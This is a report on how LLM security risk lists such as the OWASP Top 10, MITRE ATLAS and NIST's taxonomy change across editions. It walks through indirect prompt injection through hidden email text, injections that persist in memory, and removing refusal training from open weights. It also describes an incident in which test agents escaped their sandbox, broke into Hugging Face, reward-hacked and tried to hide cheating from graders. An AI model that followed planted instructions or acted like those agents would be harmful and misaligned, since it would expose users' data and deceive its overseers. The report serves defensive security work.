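# Keeping LLM security risk lists current as attacks and open-weight models change

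## Security risk lists and open-weight models

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to the text it is given. Companies build LLMs into chatbots, coding tools, document search and email assistants. These products fail in ways that older software did not, and few security teams have time to work out all of those ways themselves. Many teams start from a risk list, which is a published, standardised set of named security risks. The best known is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation. Each dated version of a list is called an edition, and each named risk is called an entry, with a description, attack scenarios and recommended defences.

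A security risk list gives people a common vocabulary. OWASP (2026) addresses its list to developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers, who otherwise share little jargon. The software consultancy Thoughtworks reports in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that teams without shared terms often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

Testers can also use a risk list to decide what to test. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security testing for AI products, recommends naming the product feature that makes each of the ten entries reachable. If no feature matches an entry, either the risk does not apply or the tester has missed part of the product. Some entries can't be tested through a chat window alone. For example, to check where a model file came from, a tester needs access to the systems that built and delivered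 the product.

OWASP's publications have no legal force, but Respan notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline and that they appear in procurement questionnaires and audit findings. An outdated list does the most damage in audits and purchasing, because a supplier can answer every question on a form truthfully and still be open to an attack that the form leaves out.

### A malicious email

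Security specialists distinguish between five terms that non-specialists tend to confuse: weakness, attack technique, threat actor, incident and risk. Suppose a firm gives its staff an assistant that can read their inboxes, summarise their emails and send replies. An outsider sends an employee an email about a delivery. Below the visible text, the sender has hidden an instruction in white letters on a white background, telling the assistant to find the latest invoices and forward them to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the message and forwards the invoices.

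Two weaknesses, or flaws, made this possible. First, unlike a database, which can distinguish a command from a value, a model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and the text of the email as a single stream, and Respan explains that nothing in that stream enforces a boundary between them. Second, the firm let the assistant send mail without anyone's approval.

The attack technique is the method, in this case prompt injection, in which text or other input makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Specialists call this kind indirect because the instructions come from a document the model reads rather than from the user. The threat actor is whoever sent the message. The incident is the specific event, in this case those invoices going out that morning.

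*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as a measure of how far a possible event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. Risk can change even when the weakness does not. If the firm removes the email assistant's permission to send mail, the same technique still fools the model as easily as before, but the risk is much smaller. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, from the security training company HackerDNA, describes a check of this kind that the 2026 edition borrows from the programmer Simon Willison, who calls it the "lethal trifecta". An agent (a system in which a model uses tools and takes actions over several steps) is in danger when it can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. The email assistant can do all three, and removing any one of these abilities blocks the most damaging route of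 attack.

The example is realistic. *OWASP LLM top 10*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a demonstrated attack in which Microsoft's Copilot assistant leaked secrets without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft patched the flaw in May 2025. Wiz adds that in April 2026 the security firm Forcepoint catalogued ten hidden-instruction payloads already in circulation, including white-on-white text in PDF files. A demonstration like the one against Copilot proves that the weakness exists and the technique works, but not how often criminals use it, which is much harder to find out.

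### Four reference works and their units

The OWASP list ranks risks and gives each an identifier, such as LLM01:2026. It is maintained by OWASP's GenAI Security Project, an open community that, according to OWASP (2026), has more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn and drew on hundreds of experts for the 2026 edition. The project also publishes a companion Top 10 for Agentic Applications. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security scanner maker Invicti, the LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor with tools and memory. The email assistant is somewhere in between, so its owners need both lists.

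MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attackers' techniques, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE (2023) describes it as a "living knowledge base" that draws on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by security teams. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) groups techniques under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as reconnaissance, initial access or exfiltration (getting stolen data out). It also labels each technique's maturity as feasible, demonstrated or realized. The malicious email would involve several techniques, including prompt injection, hiding a prompt from human readers, and using an agent's tools. ATLAS has no top ten and is far longer than OWASP's list. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* counts roughly 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, or about 170 with sub-techniques.

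NIST AI 100-2, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a taxonomy of classes of attack on machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities, access and knowledge. For generative AI they use five main headings: loss of availability, loss of integrity, loss of privacy, misuse, and supply chain attacks. A class can fall under several headings, and prompt injection appears under four. Indirect prompt injection has its own identifier, which for the stolen invoices would come under privacy. The guidance is voluntary and leaves each organisation to decide what level of risk is acceptable, on the grounds that this depends too much on the use.

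CVE and CWE are older catalogues that cover software in general, and MITRE started both and still runs them. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) assigns a number to each specific flaw in a product. HackerDNA cites CVE-2025-64513, an access-control flaw in Milvus, a database that many AI search systems use, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw, such as CWE-200, the exposure of sensitive information to someone without authorisation. SecureFlag, a training company, cites CWE-200 in its guidance on leaks of a model's hidden instructions. A CVE number works best for a flaw that a vendor can patch, such as the Copilot flaw. It works less well for models' general inability to separate instructions from data, because a vendor can't patch that and no single vendor is responsible for it.

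People move between these lists and frameworks using a crosswalk, a table that matches the entries of one to those of another. The 2026 OWASP edition includes a crosswalk to nine external frameworks.

### The ten entries of the 2026 OWASP list

SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, lists the entries in the order below. All of them could affect the email assistant.

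| Rank | Entry | What goes wrong | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | A message carries hidden instructions |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaches a channel that nobody authorised | A reply to a customer quotes a colleague's salary |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires | An assistant meant only to read mail can also delete it |
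| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or other component from outside is faulty or malicious | The downloaded model file is a tampered copy |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data or the model so that harmful behaviour is built in | A trigger phrase planted in training data switches off the spam warning |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, blocks the service or lets an attacker clone the model | One crafted message sets off hundreds of costly model calls |
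| 7 | Misinformation | The model produces a wrong but believable answer, and a person or program acts on it | A summary gives the wrong payment deadline |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Instructions or tool descriptions that users should not see leak out | The assistant recites its own filtering rules |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attackers exploit the similarity search that picks documents for the model | A search brings up another company's mail |
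| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | A summary contains code that the browser then runs |

The embeddings in the ninth entry are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, which software uses to find passages similar to a question. The first entry, prompt injection, is broader than its name suggests because OWASP's definition covers input from legitimate users as well as attackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

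The ten entries on OWASP's list describe different kinds of things. Prompt injection is a technique. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as a weakness, regardless of why the model malfunctions. Supply chain is closer to an entry point for problems. Misinformation can occur without an attacker, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude inaccuracy that involves no adversary from their taxonomy. If a team uses the list as a test plan, some entries will therefore call for a simulated attack, some for a review of permissions, and some for ordinary quality control.

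### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

Who holds the model matters a good deal for several of these entries. A model consists mostly of its weights, often many billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds. The weights of a closed model stay on servers controlled by the developer or a licensed host, and customers use the model through a service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as files that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify. "Open-weight" is a looser term than "open source" because the developer may keep the training data and code private.

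People usually modify a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might do this to teach a model its drafting style. The result can be a full new set of weights or an adapter, a small file that the user loads on top of the original. People now share adapters as separate downloads, as Respan points out, so the supply chain entry has more to cover.

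Fine-tuning can also alter what a model refuses to do. Developers build some safeguards against misuse into the model's weights by training it to decline certain requests. Other safeguards operate outside the model, such as input and output filters, usage monitoring, and account checks that let a provider block abusers. The provider of a closed model controls both kinds. A person who downloads open weights gets only the trained refusals, and can remove them with further training. MITRE accordingly treats changes to a model's weights as a form of jailbreak (a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards), alongside cleverly worded prompts, and notes that people share the altered copies in public model registries.

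A product with an open-weight model inside it can still be well defended. The firm with the email assistant can put filters and permission checks around a downloaded model just as it would around a closed one, though it has to build and maintain more of them itself. The fraudster who runs a private copy to help write the malicious message has no reason to install any filter. A risk list has to treat these two cases separately, because the first is about securing a component and the second is about what attackers can do.

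### Three meanings of "without restrictions"

People who call an open-weight model "unrestricted" sometimes mean that its licence is permissive. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and sell the model, but it doesn't affect how the model behaves. For example, OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in 2025, and it had trained them to refuse some requests.

Others mean that the model never had safety training. Developers often publish a base model, which is trained to do little more than continue text. Meta did so with Llama 2 in 2023, alongside a chat version trained to refuse harmful requests. The base model has no refusal training to overcome, but it has also had less training in following instructions.

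Someone can also remove an open-weight model's safety training after release. MITRE cites work in which fine-tuning undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model. Meta's licence prohibited a range of harmful uses, which gave Meta legal grounds to object, but the company could not physically stop anyone who already had the files.

For security purposes, an unrestricted model is one that was never trained to refuse requests or no longer refuses them, whatever its licence. A buyer still needs to know which, because a third party who removed the refusals may also have changed other things, which adds supply chain and poisoning risks. A base model obtained directly from its developer is still the file the developer made.

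Each edition of a risk list records what its authors knew at the time. Attack techniques and products keep changing after that, and nobody can recall model weights once they are public. Anyone who maintains or relies on such a list therefore needs to know why it falls behind and which of its risks change when the weights are public.

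## Deciding what the list covers and where one risk ends

The maintainers of a risk list first have to decide whose systems they want to protect. A company that trains a model worries that someone will steal it. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model worries more about what the product can reach. A bank whose customers receive fraudulent emails written with a model may have no model of its own. OWASP wrote its LLM list for people who build products, which explains some of its choices. Few of them own a model worth stealing, and the 2025 edition dropped the 2023 edition's entry for model theft. Most of them do pay for queries, and cloning a model by sending it huge numbers of questions now comes under Unbounded Consumption, according to the security testing company DeepStrike.

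The maintainers also have to decide how much ordinary software security to repeat in the list. The security company CrowdStrike contrasts the LLM list with OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications, which covers flaws such as faulty logins and access controls. An LLM product can have these flaws too, and a team that tests only for the LLM entries will miss them.

OWASP has never settled whether an entry should name a technique, a weakness or a harm. The theft of invoices through the email assistant comes under Prompt Injection if an analyst classifies it by method, under Excessive Agency if by the permission that made it possible, and under Sensitive Information Disclosure if by the result. Anyone counting incidents has to choose one of these or count the same theft three times. Weaknesses probably make the most durable entries, because a developer can fix a weakness without knowing who will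 attack or how. But testers need techniques to try, and a board approving the budget will want to know about harms.

### Broad entries and narrow entries

A broad entry can cover techniques invented after the maintainers wrote it. Prompt Injection has kept its name through all three editions, while the products it applies to have changed from chatbots to agents with access to company systems.

Narrow entries go out of date faster. The 2023 edition had one called Insecure Plugin Design, when "plugin" was the usual word for an add-on that let ChatGPT use an outside service. OpenAI shut down its plugin system in April 2024, and OWASP's 2025 edition, published that November, had no such entry. The danger remained because models still call outside tools, and the new edition covered it mainly under Excessive Agency.

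No product can clearly pass a test for a broad entry. An email assistant, for example, is open to prompt injection because every current model is to some degree. A tester can answer a narrower question in an afternoon, such as whether text in an incoming email can make the assistant's summary load an image from an outside address. The answer matters because the image's address can carry stolen data out of the firm. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition added this route to Improper Output Handling, along with terminal windows, where control codes hidden in a model's output can do more than display text.

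OWASP compromises by giving entries broad names and listing narrow attack scenarios under them, so that maintainers can replace a scenario without renaming the entry. This works for testers who read the scenarios, but less well in procurement, where a buyer may ask only whether the supplier has dealt with "LLM01". A supplier that has tested only typed text can answer yes.

### Three editions compared

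According to DeepStrike, the first version of the list came out in August 2023, a minor update that October, the 2025 edition in November 2024 and the 2026 edition in August 2026. The first ten rows below are the risks in the 2023 edition, as listed by Cyber Compliance Watch. The last two are entries that OWASP added in the 2025 edition.

| 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | What OWASP did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | Kept the name, widened the scope in 2026 |
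| Insecure Output Handling | Improper Output Handling | Improper Output Handling | Renamed it in 2025, widened it in 2026 |
| Training Data Poisoning | Data and Model Poisoning | Data and Model Poisoning | Renamed and widened it in 2025, added subverted fine-tuning in 2026 |
| Model Denial of Service | Unbounded Consumption | Unbounded Consumption | Renamed and widened it in 2025, reframed it in 2026 |
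| Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Supply Chain | Supply Chain | Shortened the name in 2025, added misplaced trust in model files and similar components in 2026 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Kept it |
| Insecure Plugin Design | None | None | Merged it, mainly into Excessive Agency, in 2025 |
| Excessive Agency | Excessive Agency | Excessive Agency | Kept it, added references to the agentic list in 2026 |
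| Overreliance | Misinformation | Misinformation | Renamed it in 2025, extended it to wrong actions in 2026 |
| Model Theft | None | None | Dropped it in 2025, moved cloning through queries to Unbounded Consumption |
| None | System Prompt Leakage | Hidden Context Exposure | Added it in 2025, renamed and widened it in 2026 |
| None | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Added it in 2025, left the scope unchanged in 2026 |

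OWASP has renamed, merged and dropped entries, but it has not yet split one in two within the list. It widens entries much more often. The denial of service entry, for instance, began as a risk to availability, in which an attacker floods the model until it stops responding. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* describes how the 2025 edition added "denial of wallet", in which the service stays up but the victim's bill grows. An attacker can do this by asking the model for a very long answer.

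By 2026 the entry's main concern was requests that cost the victim more than they cost the attacker. Invicti notes that a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before replying, can do a great deal of expensive computation in response to one cheap message. Limiting only the number of requests is therefore too weak a defence, and the 2026 edition calls for spending caps and limits on tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers usually bill. The entry has kept the same name since 2025, but a defence that looked adequate then may no longer be enough.

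### Why System Prompt Leakage became Hidden Context Exposure

A system prompt is the set of instructions an operator gives a model before the user's messages. It might tell the email assistant to be polite and never to discuss salaries. Everything the model reads for one reply is called its context, and the system prompt is only a small part of it. The email assistant's context would also include a description of the tool that sends mail, the employee's role and permissions, and perhaps a page of company policy the software has looked up. Users normally see none of this.

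Under the 2025 name, "System Prompt Leakage", a team could guard the system prompt and overlook the other hidden material. Invicti says the name changed because it suggested a narrow problem that a team could contain. The 2026 entry covers all of the hidden material, and SecureFlag counts it as exposed whether the model repeats it or an attacker infers or reconstructs it.

Attackers want this material because it helps them plan. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, calls gathering it AI reconnaissance. An outsider might ask an assistant what it can do, which tools it has, what roles its users can hold and which requests it refuses. None of these questions looks hostile, but together the answers can help an attacker tailor a generic attack to that product. The research group Meiri leads at Akamai, an internet security company, studied more than 170 assistants in real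 use and found that an assistant may refuse a direct request for secrets and still describe its tools and limits. Meiri gives no figure for how many did so, and Akamai is about to sell a detector for this kind of probing, so the research is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

The 2026 edition treats exposure as something that makes other risks worse, and its severity scale runs from informational to critical. If the email assistant reveals that it must be polite, the leak does little harm. If it reveals exactly how to call the tool that sends mail, an attacker can write a better injection. If the context contains a password, the leak is a serious incident by itself.

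That password also shows how two entries overlap. Leaking it is both Hidden Context Exposure and Sensitive Information Disclosure, so two testers can correctly file the same finding under different numbers. According to Invicti, OWASP reduces the overlap in this edition by telling developers to assume that attackers can discover hidden context, and so to keep no secrets there. In a product that follows this advice, the Hidden Context Exposure entry is mostly about reconnaissance.

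The wider name also covers leaks that the usual tests miss. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, concerns models that hold health records or financial documents in their hidden context. It reports that even when a model never quotes a secret verbatim, its replies can contain statistical traces from which an attacker can work out sensitive facts. SecureFlag's definition covers this, but a tester who searches the replies for copied passages would find nothing wrong.

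### How Prompt Injection came to cover images, audio and stored memory

OWASP widened its first entry without renaming it. Respan says the 2026 edition added attacks that put instructions inside an image or audio file. The 2025 edition had already mentioned instructions hidden in images, so for images the change is partly one of emphasis. These attacks work because a model that accepts pictures can read the words in them and may follow them as instructions, just as it may with typed text. The sender of the malicious email could put the instruction in a scanned invoice or a voice message, and a filter that checks only the email's text would let it through. Invicti describes this route as mostly undefended.

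Stored memory can keep an attack going after its source is deleted. Suppose the email assistant keeps notes between sessions, and the hidden instruction tells it to save a note that copies of all invoices go to an outside address. Deleting the email then doesn't help, because the assistant reads the note in the next session and acts on it. An instruction can also persist in a document store that the model searches. To catch this, testers have to plant the instruction in one session and look for its effect in another, which many simple test suites never do.

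The entry also gained a lot of text on agents. *Why read the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 now, part 2* (2026), a Japanese-language column by the IT services company NTT Data Intellilink, quotes an example in which an attacker writes somewhere that a company trusts but almost anyone can post, such as a support ticket. An employee's AI assistant reads the ticket and acts with the employee's permissions. It may copy out source code or database contents that the attacker had no right to access.

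New research keeps describing attacks that are hard to place inside or outside the entry. *Position: Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (2026) shows that a model can carry information between sessions without any memory feature. The model hides a little information in its output, perhaps in code it was asked to write. When the user later pastes the code back in for changes, the model reads the hidden information and adds to it, until enough has built up to trigger a planted behaviour. The authors call this a "time bomb". It resembles an injection that persists in memory, but there is no memory store for a security team to clean. If the behaviour came from tampered training, the case belongs under Data and Model Poisoning, and both entries are worded broadly enough to cover it.

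### Stable names and multiplying techniques

The names on OWASP's list changed little between the 2025 and 2026 editions, although people who write about AI security often stress how quickly everything changes. Nine of the ten names survived and OWASP renamed one. Meiri calls the new edition "more evolution than revolution". The previous revision changed far more, although it came after 15 months and the 2026 revision came after 21. Only Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency kept their names in that earlier revision.

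Over the same period, the number of catalogued techniques grew quickly. The security company Akto reports that Zenity Labs, the research arm of the security company Zenity, contributed 14 agent-related techniques and sub-techniques to MITRE ATLAS in October 2025, and that more followed in 2026. One addition that Zenity helped shape covers attackers who misuse AI service APIs. It was inspired by SesameOp, a backdoor that received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, where the traffic could pass for normal use. Such a backdoor can affect victims who have built nothing with a language model, so the technique has no obvious place on the LLM list.

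A list of weaknesses can stay the same while the number of attack techniques grows, because most new techniques exploit the same few weaknesses, such as models that read instructions and data in one stream and products that give a model more permissions than it needs. The growth of ATLAS is also a poor measure of how inventive attackers have become. Zenity took its 14 contributions from a catalogue it already kept, so the jump in October 2025 reflects when Zenity donated them as much as any increase in new attacks.

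Still, the nine surviving names understate how much the field changed. Unbounded Consumption and Prompt Injection changed a good deal under the same titles. Excessive Agency rose to third place, though NTT Data Intellilink found little new in its text and concluded that a danger people had already foreseen was now appearing in practice. The list is also limited to ten entries, and between the two editions OWASP started a second list of ten. Many new risks from agents went there, so they could not displace entries on the first.

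### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP published this second list on December 9, 2025, and dated it 2026. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* notes that the two lists come out on different cycles, although OWASP designed them to be used together. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition of the LLM list, published eight months after the agentic list, was the first to include an explicit boundary between the model as a component and the model as an actor.

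The table gives the agentic entries and the closest matches on the LLM list.

| Agentic entry | What goes wrong | Closest LLM entries |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Someone changes what the agent is trying to achieve | Prompt Injection |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Excessive Agency |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with borrowed or inherited permissions that it should not have | Excessive Agency |
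| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool or another agent from outside is malicious | Supply Chain |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code | Improper Output Handling |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False or hostile content stays in what the agent remembers | Prompt Injection, Data and Model Poisoning |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages from one another | No close match |
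| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | No close match |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves a harmful action because the agent seems trustworthy | Misinformation |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its intended function or authorised scope | Excessive Agency, in part |

The agentic list adds most where several agents work together or where the agent's own conduct is the problem. Elsewhere, the two lists largely overlap. For example, a hidden instruction in an email is Prompt Injection on one list and Agent Goal Hijack on the other. Which label fits depends mainly on whether the analyst is looking at the input or at what the agent did next.

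A change to the software around a model can also change which list applies, even if the model stays the same. An assistant that only drafts replies is a component, but it becomes an actor if an update lets it send them and remember what it sent. The team that shipped the update may not notice that it now needs the agentic list as well. To address this, OWASP cross-references the agentic list in entries such as Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption, and tells readers that neither list is complete without the other.

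### Cisco's criticism and the case for a short list

Cisco researchers published a rival to these frameworks in the same month that the agentic list came out. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that OWASP, ATLAS and NIST each cover only part of the field. They rated existing frameworks on seven points. They gave OWASP a "yes" for AI security; a "partial" for the life cycle, for agents and tools, and for the supply chain; and a "no" for harmful content, for media other than text, and for combining everything in one scheme. They gave Cisco's own framework a "yes" on all seven.

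Since Chang and colleagues chose the criteria as well as the marks, the perfect score means little. The "no" OWASP received for other media was harsh, given that its 2025 edition mentioned images, and the 2026 edition goes further. The "no" for harmful content reflects a disagreement about scope. Cisco's framework has 25 categories of harmful content because it is meant to cover safety and security together, whereas OWASP set out to write a security list. An attacker may well combine the two, for instance by using prompt injection both to get past a content filter and to steal data, but a product team may have different people working on each.

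Their point about the life cycle is stronger. They want a framework to follow a system from data collection through training and deployment to incident response. OWASP's entries on poisoning and the supply chain address the early stages, but most of the others concern a product that is already running, and none is about handling an incident.

Cisco's framework is also much more detailed, with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. Direct prompt injection, for example, is one of four techniques under the Goal Hijacking objective. A testing team can write a test for each sub-technique and report which tests failed. OWASP's Prompt Injection entry is too broad for that.

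The framework stops at sub-techniques. Chang and colleagues don't try to catalogue procedures, the specific instructions and tools that attackers use, because there are too many and they change too quickly. Dividing techniques into sub-techniques also doesn't settle where one risk ends. The framework lists each technique under one objective, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a technique often serves several.

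The argument for ten entries is that people can remember them and that choosing ten forces the maintainers to say what matters most. A catalogue of 171 items is a better source of tests but gives a small team less help in deciding where to begin. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, makes this case in OWASP's announcement of the 2026 edition, saying that the high place of Excessive Agency "tells enterprises where to start". Zenity also supplied the new techniques to ATLAS and sees a use for both kinds of document. That seems right, because a short list can set priorities and point to a longer catalogue for the tests, as long as nobody mistakes it for a complete test plan.

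### Classifying the Hugging Face breach

OWASP already classifies real incidents under its own lists. Claw Times reports that an April 2026 round-up matched eight incidents to both the LLM list and the agentic list. An event three months later is harder to classify.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had reduced the models' safeguards and blocked their direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) announced that the models had found a previously unknown flaw in supporting software, used it to get online, and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, to look for the answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents also used login credentials that people had left exposed online and passed information to one another through messages left in the shared software.

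Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew the source. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an outside attacker directing autonomous agents, perhaps with a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The company reported the intrusion to the police. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and that no human had told them to attack.

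The table breaks the event into parts and gives the nearest entry or technique in each framework.

| Part of the breach | LLM list | Agentic list | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break out of the test environment | Excessive Agency, in part | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Escape to Host |
| Agents leave messages that draw other agents away from their tasks | Prompt Injection, loosely | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Prompt injection, loosely |
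| Agents look for the answers instead of solving the exercises | None | Rogue Agents | None |
| Agents log in with exposed credentials | None | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Valid Accounts |
| A malicious dataset runs code on Hugging Face's servers | None | None | Exploit Public-Facing Application |

Part of the difficulty is that the breach involved two systems with different owners. OpenAI's agents misbehaved, which is the kind of problem the OWASP lists cover. Hugging Face was broken into through flaws in software that processes datasets, and the break-in didn't require fooling any of Hugging Face's own language models. For Hugging Face's side of the breach, a general catalogue of software weaknesses is more useful than either Top 10.

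Excessive Agency seems the natural heading for OpenAI's half, because the entry applies whatever the reason for the model's behaviour. Its usual remedy, granting fewer permissions, would have helped but would not have been enough. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login to the supporting software, and later removed that login, but the agents also exploited unknown flaws to get access that nobody had granted.

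The absence of a human attacker causes more trouble. ATLAS describes what adversaries do. If an analyst treats the agents as the adversary, its techniques fit the individual steps quite well but don't explain why the agents took them. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a good score. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the exercises the agents discussed in their messages were among these 198. Earlier training had also rewarded some shortcuts of this kind. The remedies therefore include better exercises and different training, which a product team that licenses a finished model can't provide.

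Rogue Agents is the closest entry to the cause, though "rogue" suggests an intent that is hard to establish. OpenAI says the models were not malicious. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account of the breach, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But OpenAI also found that models sometimes tried to hide cheating from the automatic graders by erasing or altering their outputs or message logs. None of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of their tool use affected the logs that graders and monitors see. An entry defined by what an agent did beyond its authority can cover all of this without anyone having to determine its intent.

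Some people have proposed other headings. The AEGIS Initiative's *ATX-1* (2026), a catalogue from a small project, is devoted to how agents themselves act, on the grounds that existing catalogues start from an adversary who attacks a system. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames the organisation running the test. OpenAI's own chronology gives that view some support. On June 27, before the breach, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Neither OWASP list has an entry for warnings that people misjudge.

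Between July 16 and July 21, the supposed attacker was dropped from the case, but the flaws in Hugging Face's software and the steps of the intrusion stayed the same. An incident record that listed the actor separately from the weaknesses and techniques would have needed only one correction, to the actor entry.

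## Collecting evidence of attacks and failures

OWASP ranked the entries in earlier editions of its list by expert judgement, partly because it had little data. The software security company ReversingLabs quotes Steve Wilson, who founded the list, as saying that 2026 was the first time the project "had enough data for it to really weigh into the decision making". The data consisted of incident records, which are reports in public databases about attacks, vulnerabilities or harms involving an AI system.

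Maintainers can draw on five main kinds of source. Nobody designed any of them to show which LLM risks are most common.

| Source | What it covers | What it misses | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability databases | Flaws in named products | Attacks that need no patchable flaw | Sometimes years before anyone finds the flaw, then a queue for review |
| AI incident databases | Harms that someone has described in public | Anything the victim keeps quiet | Until a news story or other account appears |
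| Developers' threat reports | Misuse of the developer's own service | Misuse of models that run elsewhere | Often months |
| Research papers | Attacks that work in tests | How often criminals use them | Months, for testing and publication |
| Scans of exposed servers | Machines that anyone on the internet can reach | Private machines, and what people do with the exposed ones | Months, if the scan tracks changes |

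If the theft of invoices through the email assistant really happened, it could leave no public record. A vulnerability database would include it only if someone traced it to a flaw in a particular product. An AI incident database would need a public account, and the firm has good reason not to give one. The model's developer might see nothing odd, because the assistant was reading and sending mail as usual. Researchers might describe the technique without hearing of this theft, and a scan would miss an assistant behind the firm's login page.

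### Vulnerability databases and their queues

Vulnerability databases are the easiest of these sources to count, but their operators are overwhelmed. The US National Vulnerability Database adds details to each CVE, such as a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST (2026), which runs the database, reports that CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. It added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

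NIST stopped trying to process everything that month. SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software* reports that it now gives priority to certain groups of flaws, including those in a US government catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The rest still appear in the database, but without the extra details. NIST also moved its backlog of older entries into a category called "Not Scheduled". A flaw in a little-known agent framework will probably go without those details for a long time unless criminals are already using it. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to prioritize a particular entry, and the maintainers of an LLM risk list could do this for the products they care about.

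GitHub runs its own database of security advisories. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*, counted 288,604 advisories there in August 2025, of which GitHub had reviewed 23,563, or 8%. The share is low partly because GitHub doesn't review advisories about software outside the package systems it supports. Advisories that a project's maintainers publish on GitHub tend to be reviewed sooner than those that arrive through the national database. Projects that publish this way are also better maintained on average and more likely to have a security policy. Evidence therefore arrives sooner from well-run projects, which may not have the worst problems.

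Even a reviewed advisory has no field to show whether a language model was involved. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) had to work this out by hand. They searched a year of GitHub advisories for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain" and found 295 matching advisories. After reading about all 133 affected packages, they concluded that 35 of the advisories, or 12%, concerned software with no real connection to language models. They then labelled a random 100 of the remaining advisories with the entries of OWASP's 2025 edition.

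The Supply Chain category applied to 44 advisories, Excessive Agency to 20 and Prompt Injection to 18. No advisory fitted Misinformation or System Prompt Leakage. Shifat and colleagues think this may reflect what people report rather than an absence of these risks. That is plausible, since few developers would file a security advisory about a factual error in a chatbot's answer.

Thirty-seven of the 100 advisories needed more than one label. Seven of those 37 involved Prompt Injection, Improper Output Handling and Excessive Agency together. Typically, an attacker's prompt shaped the model's output, the software passed that output on unchecked, and another component ran it as a command. GitHub would usually label such a case as an ordinary software flaw, such as command injection. That label is correct and identifies what a programmer should fix, but it leaves out the model's part in the attack.

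### The records behind the 2026 edition

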